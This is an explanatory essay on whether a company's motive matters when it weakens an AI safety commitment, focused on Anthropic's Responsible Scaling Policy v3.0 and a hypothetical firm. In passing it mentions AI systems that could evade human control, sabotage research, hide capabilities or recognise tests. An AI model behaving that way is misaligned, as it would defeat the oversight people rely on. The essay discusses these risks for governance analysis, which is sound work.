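# Does the Motive Behind a Weakened AI Safety Commitment Matter for Judging It?

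## What is being judged when a company loosens a safety commitment

In an AI safety framework, a company publicly states which capabilities of its AI models it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. These capabilities could help cause a catastrophe, for example by guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon or by automating AI research. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

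Several of these companies have since loosened their promises. A weakening revision is a change that removes or narrows something the company had said it would do, or makes it optional. Regulators, ratings organisations, investors, journalists and the company's own staff then have to decide how to judge it. They can consider only the new text and its likely effects, or they can also ask why the company made the change and, if they find bad faith, trust all its remaining promises less.

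### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, an idea Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them there. In Karnofsky's example, a model could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) where terrorists would be very unlikely to reach them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model,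 or even store it, until it can.

Someone has to determine whether the "if" condition has been met. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which amateurs try to build the real weapon, so developers mostly use easier stand-ins, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but one that does well may or may not, so some companies introduce the safeguards early as a buffer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model to be over a threshold.

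Some frameworks also contain an escape clause, which states in advance when the company may depart from a commitment. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. A company that invokes such a clause is acting within its commitment rather than rewriting it, even if a rewrite would have led to the same safeguards. Adding an escape clause to a commitment that had none is itself a weakening revision, because it makes an outright promise conditional.

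### Who writes the frameworks and who judges the changes

Companies write and amend these documents themselves. Under the Anthropic rules that METR reproduces, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the company's usual decision process. At G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, a board of the firm's own officers proposes changes and an executive committee approves them. Several people take part in each of these decisions, and they may have different reasons for supporting a change.

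Outsiders get involved after a company has changed its framework. California's Senate Bill 53 gives a large developer thirty days to publish any material modification and a justification for it. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must keep a changelog that describes how and why they updated the framework, and must give the EU's AI Office access to each update within five business days. California can also fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which the developer wrote and can rewrite. However, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

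Outside groups also rate companies on safety. Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%. They expect regulators, investors, campaigners and businesses that build on the models to use such assessments. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has long pressed for action against catastrophic AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which seven outside reviewers grade companies on 37 indicators. Axios reported in July 2026, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

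Most changes to safety commitments seem to weaken them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tracked 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and found that 75% of the changes traced weakened or removed a commitment. The exact figure should be treated with some caution because a Claude model did the first pass of the coding and no second person coded the material independently.

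The main example from here on is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February. In it, the company gave up its earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short, arguing that one developer could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone.

### Motive, stated reason, justification and bad faith

An invented case is easier to start with because we can know all the facts. A hypothetical company called Tarn has a safety framework that applies if a model can coach an amateur through making a nerve agent. Tarn can't release such a model until an outside laboratory has tested the safeguards and reported the result. When a model crosses that threshold, Tarn replaces the outside test with one by its own staff, explaining on its website that outside laboratories are too slow to keep up with new models.

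In fact the laboratory had offered to finish within two weeks, and the executives who made the decision knew it. They feared that the safeguards would fail the test and that Tarn would then lose a large contract. Unknown to anyone at Tarn, the laboratory's computers were badly protected, and no other laboratory could do the work. Sending the model to the laboratory would have exposed it to theft, a worse danger than any the test could have removed.

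The stated reason, meaning the explanation that a company or its staff give for a revision, is that laboratories are slow. The motive is the consideration that actually moved the people who decided, whether or not they disclosed it, and here that was the contract. A justification is a consideration that would make the revision right, whether or not it moved anyone. Tarn has one in the laboratory's poor security, by sheer luck. (What California's law calls a justification is, in these terms, only a stated reason. It comes from the company, and it may or may not match the motive or make the change right.)

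The executives' bad faith lay in how they used these considerations, since they gave a reason for the change that they knew was not the real one. It is not a further consideration. A company can also act in bad faith earlier, by making a commitment it does not mean to keep. If Tarn's executives had privately agreed, on the day they adopted the outside test, to drop it the first time it threatened a sale, they would have acted in bad faith then, even if they later explained frankly why they dropped it.

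Small changes to the story show more clearly how motive, justification and public explanation differ. If Tarn had announced that it was dropping the test to save a contract, its motive would have been just as commercial, but its explanation would have been honest. Or suppose the executives had known about the weak security and acted because of it, but had cited slowness only to avoid tipping off thieves. Their motive would have matched the justification, but their public explanation would still have been false. By the definition above, that is also bad faith, though of a kind many people would forgive.

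Outsiders almost never see a company's internal reasoning. They must infer its motive from the old and new texts, the timing, the stated reason, and sometimes a leaked message or a former employee's account.

### Four objects of judgement

People who argue about a weakened safety commitment are often judging different things. For example, one person defends the new text while another criticizes the company, and each thinks the other is missing the point. It helps to ask which of four things they are judging: the new text, the act of weakening the commitment, the company's trustworthiness, or the commitments that remain.

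The new text raises the question of whether a test by Tarn's own staff protects the public as well as a test by an outside laboratory. The answer depends on how demanding the staff test is, how much the laboratory would have caught and how likely the laboratory was to leak the model. A regulator who learned about the contract months later would learn nothing new about whether a staff test of a given rigour catches what a laboratory would catch. The motive may therefore be irrelevant to this question, even when two companies adopt the same wording for opposite motives.

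The act of changing the text can itself be judged. Tarn altered its rule after a model had triggered it, which is different from altering it a year beforehand. An assessor can also ask whether the company followed its own amendment procedure, whether people had relied on the old promise, and how fully the company disclosed the change. Disclosure across the industry is poor. Zhu found that for 64% of material changes, readers of the company's own account of the revision would not learn that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a change counts as disclosed whenever the account mentions the commitment or its general class. By the stricter measure, companies failed to disclose 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

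A person can approve of a company's revised policy and still condemn the company for breaking its earlier commitment. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exchange in which Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, took roughly this position on Anthropic. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought it right to abandon it, but he also thought that people who break promises should be held accountable.

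Motive is central to judging trustworthiness, which depends on how the people who run Tarn make decisions. They removed a test because it might bring bad news, and then misdescribed what they had done. This is evidence of what they are likely to do the next time a safety measure threatens a sale. If they had acted because of the laboratory's weak security and explained this openly, the same new wording would have supported a very different judgement of their trustworthiness.

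People can argue about whether a company is trustworthy while barely discussing the text of its commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises one such exchange, which was about what kind of company Anthropic is. In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published nine complaints about Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length. The revised framework was one complaint, alongside others about computing deals, a letter to Congress and a draft bill. Amodei defended the revision as necessary for flexibility, but replied mainly by listing decisions that, by Amodei's account, had cost the company money for the sake of safety, such as strict filters on biological questions.

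A company's trustworthiness is also distinct from the credibility of each commitment it still has, meaning the probability that it will keep that commitment when doing so hurts the company. Suppose Tarn still promises to publish its test results every year and to halt training if a model begins to evade human control. A low opinion of Tarn's executives is relevant to both promises, but not necessarily to the same degree. Publishing results is fairly cheap, and outsiders can see whether Tarn has done it. Halting training could be very expensive, and Tarn's own staff would decide whether a model had begun to evade human control.

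### Two positions

Content-only assessment judges a revision by its text and likely consequences, not its motive. Its supporters can point out that safeguards protect people whatever the reason for adopting them, that outsiders can read a policy but cannot observe the motives behind it, and that scoring the wording treats every company alike. The method need not be lenient, as the SaferAI scores show. Stelling and colleagues quote the passage behind each score so that others can check it. They also want companies to publish changelogs and justifications for their revisions, because without them outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. Outsiders can examine these explanations without investigating anyone's motives. Williams and Freund (2026) take the same approach in much of *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. They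 examine what the new policy provides and what is likely to follow, and they list the loss of trust in Anthropic's other commitments as one concern among several. On the content-only view, an assessor who had already graded Tarn's new framework would not change the grade after learning about the contract.

The opposing view is that when a company is shown to have acted in bad faith, everything it still promises deserves less trust. A framework consists largely of statements about future conduct, much of which outsiders will never observe, so its value depends on whether the company will do as it has said. If the people in charge made one commitment without meaning to keep it, or lied about why they dropped it, that is evidence about whether they will keep the others. Mowshowitz argues, without requiring a finding of bad faith, that a company that breaks its promises is trusted less afterwards,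 even when it had strong reasons and was right to announce the change openly. Those who discount promises for bad faith can agree with the content-only assessor about every line of Tarn's new text, but they would still think Tarn less likely to halt training when the time comes, and would want the verdict to reflect that.

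## Judging the new text and its consequences without asking why it changed

A content-only assessor starts by comparing what the old and new documents require of the company in each situation they cover, such as when a model could help build a weapon and its safeguards are still unfinished. It is harder to estimate how the differences affect the chance of a catastrophe. The assessor can use test results, outside reviews and the behaviour of rivals as evidence for that estimate, but not the company's reasons for making the change.

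### The case for leaving motive out

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that saving someone from drowning is right whether the rescuer acts from duty or hopes for a reward. He held that motive affects the worth of the person but not the rightness of the act. By the same reasoning, a revised safety framework could be the right one even if the company adopted it to make money.

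Mill later qualified this view in reply to a critic's example of a tyrant who rescues an enemy from the sea in order to torture him. Mill said the tyrant's intention, meaning what he plans to do, differs from an ordinary rescuer's and affects whether the act is right. A company that loosens a rule because it already plans to release a particular unsafe model resembles the tyrant. So on Mill's view, an assessor can ignore why a company wants more freedom but must still consider what it plans to do with it.

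Critics who focus on motive also risk the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake, which is no reason to doubt the structure. Anthropic benefits commercially from the conclusion that one developer's pause would achieve little, but that doesn't make the conclusion false. Origins do matter when a claim rests on someone's word. If a company reports that its safeguards passed a test nobody else saw, it is fair to ask what the company stood to gain from passing.

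Zack M. Davis makes a more practical argument in *Assume Bad Faith*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong. He says that people have unstated motives so often that discovering one is a poor reason to stop engaging with what they say, and that answering their argument is usually more productive. An assessor could spend months investigating whether Tarn's executives were sincere and still not know whether a test by Tarn's own staff catches dangerous failures.

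An assessor who ignores motive can also treat companies more equally. Every company that publishes a framework provides a text to compare, but evidence about motive is patchy. Some companies' employees debate policy in public, while others say almost nothing. An assessor who deducted marks for bad motives would mostly penalize the companies whose staff speak publicly or whose messages leak.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, asked critics of version 3.0 to consider whether the new policy has good consequences. Thomas's job is no reason to dismiss the request. If keeping a pause rule would have made a catastrophe more likely, that is a serious objection to the rule.

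### What Anthropic changed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before the rewrite, matched dangerous capabilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve a temporary substitute that gave the same assurance. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one or, where the problem was security, delete the model's weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

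This did constrain Anthropic, but less than the word "pause" suggests. The company could keep training once it met the security standard, even if the safeguards against misuse were unfinished, and it expected to need the harshest measures only rarely. A footnote also let the company consider lowering its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the strictest measures are now recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

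| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Apply ASL-3 safeguards or an equivalent; otherwise withdraw the model or delete its weights | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3; no stated duty to withdraw the model if they fail |
| A model could help well-supported teams develop new weapons of this kind | Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards and planned to define them later | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; higher security is an industry recommendation |
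| A model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher | Apply ASL-3 security and make a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable | No separate threshold; Risk Reports discuss possible sabotage by AI systems |
| A model could dramatically speed up AI research | Apply at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states | Run ambitious security research and monitor internal AI development closely; security against states is an industry recommendation |
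| The company wants to train a more capable model before the required security is ready | Pause training | Delay only in two competitive situations |

The old weapons thresholds also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, while the new ones cover only chemical and biological weapons.

### When the policy still calls for delay

Both remaining delay commitments concern what Anthropic calls a "highly capable" model. In version 3.0 this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

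One commitment applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed to meet this requirement, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

The other applies when rivals are careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case for safety, it must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can. If a competitor adopts a much better individual safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

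Suppose two companies are equally advanced and neither has adequate safeguards. If both had adopted Anthropic's policy, it would not require either of them to stop, because neither has a clear lead and each has a rival with inadequate safeguards. The same holds if Anthropic has good but insufficient safeguards and a close rival has worse ones. The delay commitments also don't cover a model that could help make a biological weapon but falls short of the threshold for speeding up AI research.

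These gaps matter because competition in the industry is normally close. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It keeps the delay commitments and a sentence, added in April, in which Anthropic said it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Anthropic described that sentence as a clarification that it remained free to pause, and it creates no duty to do so.

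The definition of "highly capable" has changed more. Anthropic's models now meet it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also meet it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling is a demanding standard. If effective scale grew ninefold in a normal year, Anthropic would be looking for about an 81-fold gain, or two normal years of progress in one.

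In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The company says this better describes runaway self-improvement, which it wants to detect. The change also means that a large contribution from AI is not enough on its own to trigger the delay commitments.

The definition soon mattered in practice. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though this was uncertain. Anthropic may therefore be close to having a highly capable model, but a duty to delay would still depend on its rivals.

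### What Anthropic added

Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but says they are not hard commitments. It promises to report whether it meets them, and to try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it.

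Some of the goals are demanding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company aimed to find weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders its bug bounty programme rewards for getting past them. It met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Other goals are easier to meet. By April the company had met a goal to launch some ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than making its systems secure.

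Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its evidence, the risk that remains after safeguards, and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make Anthropic's contribution small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case about misaligned AI from eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists ways the company could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. An outsider can dispute a case like this point by point, which is hard to do with a bare assurance that a model is safe.

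Outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees an almost complete version, and publishes its findings. Later revisions gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to approve reviewers and request reviews, and required Anthropic to disclose the existence of each redaction. But under the July revision, regular-clearance staff no longer all have the right to see the unredacted report. At least 200 employees must have access to it, and the rest get a lightly redacted version.

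### Is the result safer?

Anthropic's main argument is that the total risk from all developers is what matters. A pause would make the world safer only if it reduced the risk from Anthropic's own models by more than it increased risk elsewhere. Anthropic says that increase could be large, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

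*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes another way stopping could do harm. Amodei believes a safety-conscious company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its good practices, partly to compete for staff. A leading company has more of this influence, though Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field.

This last point lowers *b*, since a pause by a leader would remove some of the pressure on everyone else. A pause that hurt the developer making it might also persuade governments that the danger is real, which could even make *b* negative. Anthropic doesn't estimate either quantity in the policy. It says the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones overtake it, had not yet arisen.

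Even if Anthropic is right about careless rivals, its argument supports only an exception for cases in which a pause would backfire, and the old policy already had something close to that. The argument is a much weaker reason to drop the duty to withdraw a model whose weapons safeguards fail, at least when no rival offers anything similar. Someone judging only the content should compare the new text with narrower revisions of this kind as well as with the old text.

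A better argument for softening the consequences of crossing a threshold is that when a finding of danger forces a company to stop, the people assessing the danger have a strong incentive not to find it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic was already saying that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models could do an entry-level researcher's work, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. A company with less to lose from admitting danger may admit it sooner. The November announcement fits this argument, though it is only one case, and securities law gave Anthropic other reasons to tell investors.

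Judged on its text alone, version 3.0 gives outsiders more information about the risks but less assurance that Anthropic will stop when those risks become too high. The extra information is a definite gain. But it reduces the danger only if somebody acts on it, and the policy leaves that decision to Anthropic.

### How the AI Safety Index handles motive

In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, seven reviewers judge companies from the outside, using evidence on 37 indicators. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause, a pattern the index calls "moving the goalposts".

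A reviewer can compare the old and new documents to establish that a company weakened its commitment. The finding would be equally true whether the company feared losing customers or sincerely believed a pause would be dangerous. The phrase "moving the goalposts" suggests a bad motive, since people usually use it of someone trying to avoid defeat, but the evidence for the finding does not depend on the motive.

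The index's 2025 editions used a similar approach. Their indicators for safety frameworks covered how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and none was about motive. The grades were low, and no company got more than a C+ overall in either edition.

The index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is much more outspoken elsewhere. In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), its chair, Max Tegmark, says Anthropic's executives "wear two faces", warning the public about AI that improves itself while promoting it to investors as a competitive advantage. He also says that AI companies are endangering everyone to enrich themselves. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, concludes that Anthropic's safety commitments are worth very little.

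These accusations raise the question of whether Anthropic will do what it has written, which a comparison of texts cannot answer. They also show why an index has reason to keep motive out of its scoring. If it graded motive, companies could dismiss low grades as the publisher's opinion of their character, but they cannot easily deny that a clause was removed.

### When motive adds nothing

The content-only method is complete if, once an assessor knows the text and the evidence, learning the motive would not change the estimate of safety. In the notation of probability:

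P(safe | text, evidence, motive) = P(safe | text, evidence)

The vertical bar means "given", and "safe" means that the company's conduct under the policy avoids catastrophe. When the equation holds, the text and evidence screen off the motive, which means that learning the motive would not change the probability of safe conduct. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether a pavement is slippery may ask whether it has rained, but once they can see exactly how wet the pavement is, they learn nothing more from the weather report.

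Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, applied this idea to experts in his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. When a famous geologist and a teenager make claims about rocks without giving reasons, people reasonably believe the geologist. But if both give their full arguments, a listener who can evaluate them should rely on the arguments and give much less weight to the geologist's reputation. The same reasoning suggests that a company's character should matter little once people can inspect its case for a policy.

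Yudkowsky noted a limit to this. A good authority is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, and we can't learn what an arguer missed by hearing the evidence they considered. A company assessing its own models may have missed evidence or left out evidence it knew about.

### When the company chooses the evidence

Yudkowsky discusses deliberate omission in another essay from 2007, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* In his example, a salesman is trying to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. Everything he says is true, but he mentions only the signs that favour a diamond. A buyer who treats these signs as if they had turned up by chance will be too confident. The buyer needs to consider what the salesman would have said if the box were empty.

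For example, suppose Tarn's safeguards are equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that safe ones pass any given test 90% of the time and unsafe ones 60%. Tarn reports three passes. If it had chosen those three tests in advance and promised to publish the results whatever they were, three passes would be about 3.4 times as likely from safe safeguards as from unsafe ones (0.9³ divided by 0.6³), and the probability that the safeguards are safe would rise from 50% to 77%.

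Now suppose that Tarn ran ten tests and published only three passes. Even unsafe safeguards would pass at least three of the ten about 99% of the time, so readers learn almost nothing from the report, and the probability that the safeguards are safe stays at about 50%. The published results are identical in both cases. Learning that Tarn's executives wanted to hide bad news would make the second case more likely, and so should lower an assessor's confidence in the safeguards.

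Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how a true statement can leave out something important. As Zinner recounts, the public version said that leading indicators pointed to AI progress accelerating by less than a factor of 2, the level at which Anthropic's threshold applies. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than 2" was accurate, but it didn't let readers see how close the figure was to the threshold. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed at that point.

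Redactions also prevented METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be the reason, and it could be a good one. But readers who can't see the forecasts have to consider whether Anthropic would also have withheld figures that were merely embarrassing, which is partly a question about motive.

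The remedy is to show the evidence to an independent reviewer. A reviewer who sees all ten of Tarn's results can assess its safeguards without knowing anything about its executives. External review is therefore especially valuable to someone who judges the text without considering motive. One weakness of the new text is that it requires Anthropic to arrange such review only under narrow conditions.

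### When the text leaves the decision to people

Even complete evidence would not be enough if the policy let executives decide what to do with it. Suppose that Tarn has a model with unfinished safeguards, and that the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 99% if it waits and 90% if it releases the model. (These numbers are invented, and the risks are far higher than for most products.) If a rule requires Tarn to wait, and Tarn obeys it, the chance is 99% whatever its executives want.

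If Tarn replaces the rule with a promise to use its judgement, the overall chance depends on how often it will wait:

P(safe) = P(wait) × 0.99 + P(release) × 0.90

Executives who made the change because the outside laboratory was insecure might wait nine times out of ten, which gives a 98.1% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Executives who made it to protect a contract might wait only two times out of ten, which gives a 91.8% chance. The risk is more than four times as high in the second case, even though the text and the test results are the same. The motive for the revision is evidence about what the company will do next, so an assessor who ignores it will misjudge the consequences, which the content-only method is supposed to measure. The same problem arises with Mill's tyrant, because an observer has to judge what he plans to do after the rescue as well as the rescue itself.

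Anthropic's rewrite moved its policy in this direction. Outside the two delay commitments, a decision to pause now rests mainly on the company's judgement, and even those commitments depend on phrases such as "strong argument" and "significant lead". The old policy also required judgement, such as whether a temporary safeguard was as good as the real one, and Anthropic could always rewrite it. The difference is one of degree, but it is large in the cases where Anthropic would lose the most by stopping.

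Discretion can also lead to caution. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Lotz reports that Amodei presented the company's measures as voluntary, and that they include an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Version 3.4 permits these decisions but would equally have permitted Anthropic to proceed without them, so nobody could have predicted them from its text.

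To predict such decisions, an assessor needs to know how the people in charge use their freedom. Their motive for taking that freedom is evidence of this, and so are their past decisions. If the record of difficult choices is long enough, the motive behind one revision might again add very little. Anthropic's record under the new policy is a little over nine months long.

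## Deciding whether a promise was broken and whether the reason excuses it

If Anthropic promised to pause and then withdrew the promise, it went back on its word, but if it only published a plan and later changed it, there may be nothing to excuse. An assessor therefore has to settle whether there was a promise, and then whether the promise already allowed for the company's reason, before it is worth asking whether a bad motive could make the change wrong.

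### What Anthropic put in writing

In version 1.0 of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for them. It also committed to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote about measuring risk, it rejected the excuse that other companies' models were dangerous too.

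In the same document, Anthropic reserved the right to change the policy as it learned more, but it had to publish each change before it took effect. It expected most updates to be incremental, such as a new safety level or a slightly different set of tests. It mentioned a substantial loosening only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible.

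Contract lawyers call a promise illusory if the person making it keeps an unlimited right to withdraw it, but a promise can be real if the right to amend it is limited. In 2002, the Supreme Court of Texas held that Halliburton had made its employees a real promise to arbitrate disputes, although it could amend the scheme, because it had to give ten days' notice before ending the scheme and could not apply amendments to disputes it already knew about. Anthropic also had to give public notice, though with no minimum period and no protection for a case already under way. The text of its policy therefore supports at least a modest promise to pause if the conditions arose while the policy stood, and to change the policy only publicly.

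Some of the company's other statements went further. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, described the policy as protocols the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. It did not mention that the company could withdraw the commitment. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) said the company was making the policy more flexible while maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

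### What staff told outsiders

Much of the dispute concerns what Anthropic's employees said to people outside the company. In 2023 a critic complained on LessWrong that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the commitment to pause, and said the critic had obviously not read the policy. Habryka sided with the critic. He argued that the security measures were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it chose, so he couldn't see how they would ever stop the company when it wanted to continue.

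After version 3.0 came out, Habryka cited this exchange as evidence that Anthropic had made a promise. According to Mowshowitz, Habryka added that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, as Ulysses was bound to keep him from going to the Sirens. Habryka also said that some had told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Hubinger answered that he had only been describing where the policy's lines were and had not said that Anthropic would never move them.

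Hubinger's account of his own comment is partly fair, since the critic had asked about conditions and he pointed to some. But he was rebutting a worry that nothing would really make Anthropic pause, so the company's right to change those conditions when they became burdensome was highly relevant, and he didn't mention it. The private conversations would be better evidence of a promise, but the account of them relies on Habryka's recollection.

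Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who asked critics to judge the new policy by its consequences, conceded part of Habryka's case in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz. Thomas thought Hubinger's comment was a bad example, taken out of context, and said no version of the policy had been clear about what a "commitment" meant in a document the company expected to amend. But he also wrote that much of the 2023 text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism and included himself among those at fault. Because Thomas had little to gain from saying so, this is probably the best public evidence that Habryka had not simply misunderstood.

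Karnofsky, who had helped devise such policies and later pushed for version 3.0 from inside Anthropic, gave a different account. He said the policies were meant to get companies working urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He said a substantial voluntary pause without regulation was never a core goal, and he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky himself had been consistent about this.

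This explains why people designed the policy, but it doesn't settle what Anthropic promised. A shop that offers refunds to attract customers hopes to pay very few, but it still owes one to someone who brings back a faulty kettle. Similarly, Anthropic could promise to pause while hoping that the promise would spur it to build safeguards in time to make a pause unnecessary.

### When an expectation becomes a promise

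The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of promising in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) fits this dispute well. He argues that promises bind people because they create expectations that others want to rely on. Suppose A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knowing that B wants to be sure of it and aiming to reassure B. If A succeeds and both of them understand all this, A must do it unless B agrees otherwise or A has some special justification. A does not have to use any particular form of words.

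Most of these conditions seem to hold for the people Habryka describes. They wanted to know whether Anthropic would stop, and employees who knew this cited the policy to reassure them. It is less clear whether a researcher chatting at an event can make a promise for the whole company. But Anthropic itself gave much the same impression in its statement to the British government.

Scanlon also thinks that people have duties to those who rely on them even when there is no promise. Someone who carelessly leads others to expect something must take reasonable steps to keep them from being harmed by relying on it. A timely warning may be enough, but sometimes the person must do what the others expected or compensate them. So even if Anthropic showed that its policy was not a promise, an assessor would still need to know who relied on it, what they lost, and when the company warned them.

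Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, pressed Anthropic on this. According to Mowshowitz, he suggested that the company had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit staff who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments had more appetite for strict regulation. He also thought it plausible, though he could not confirm it, that the commitments had helped to attract investors. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but thought a separate impression, that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, had mattered more. On regulation, he said the intention had been the opposite, to make if-then rules easier to write into law. He would not discuss fundraising.

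Karnofsky said he was surprised by how few specific examples people had given of who promised what, and who had made important plans because of it. His complaint is reasonable, because someone who can show that they took a job at Anthropic in 2024 because of the pause commitment has a much stronger grievance than someone who merely approved of the policy. Without more such examples, the evidence that a promise was made is better than the evidence that breaking it caused serious losses.

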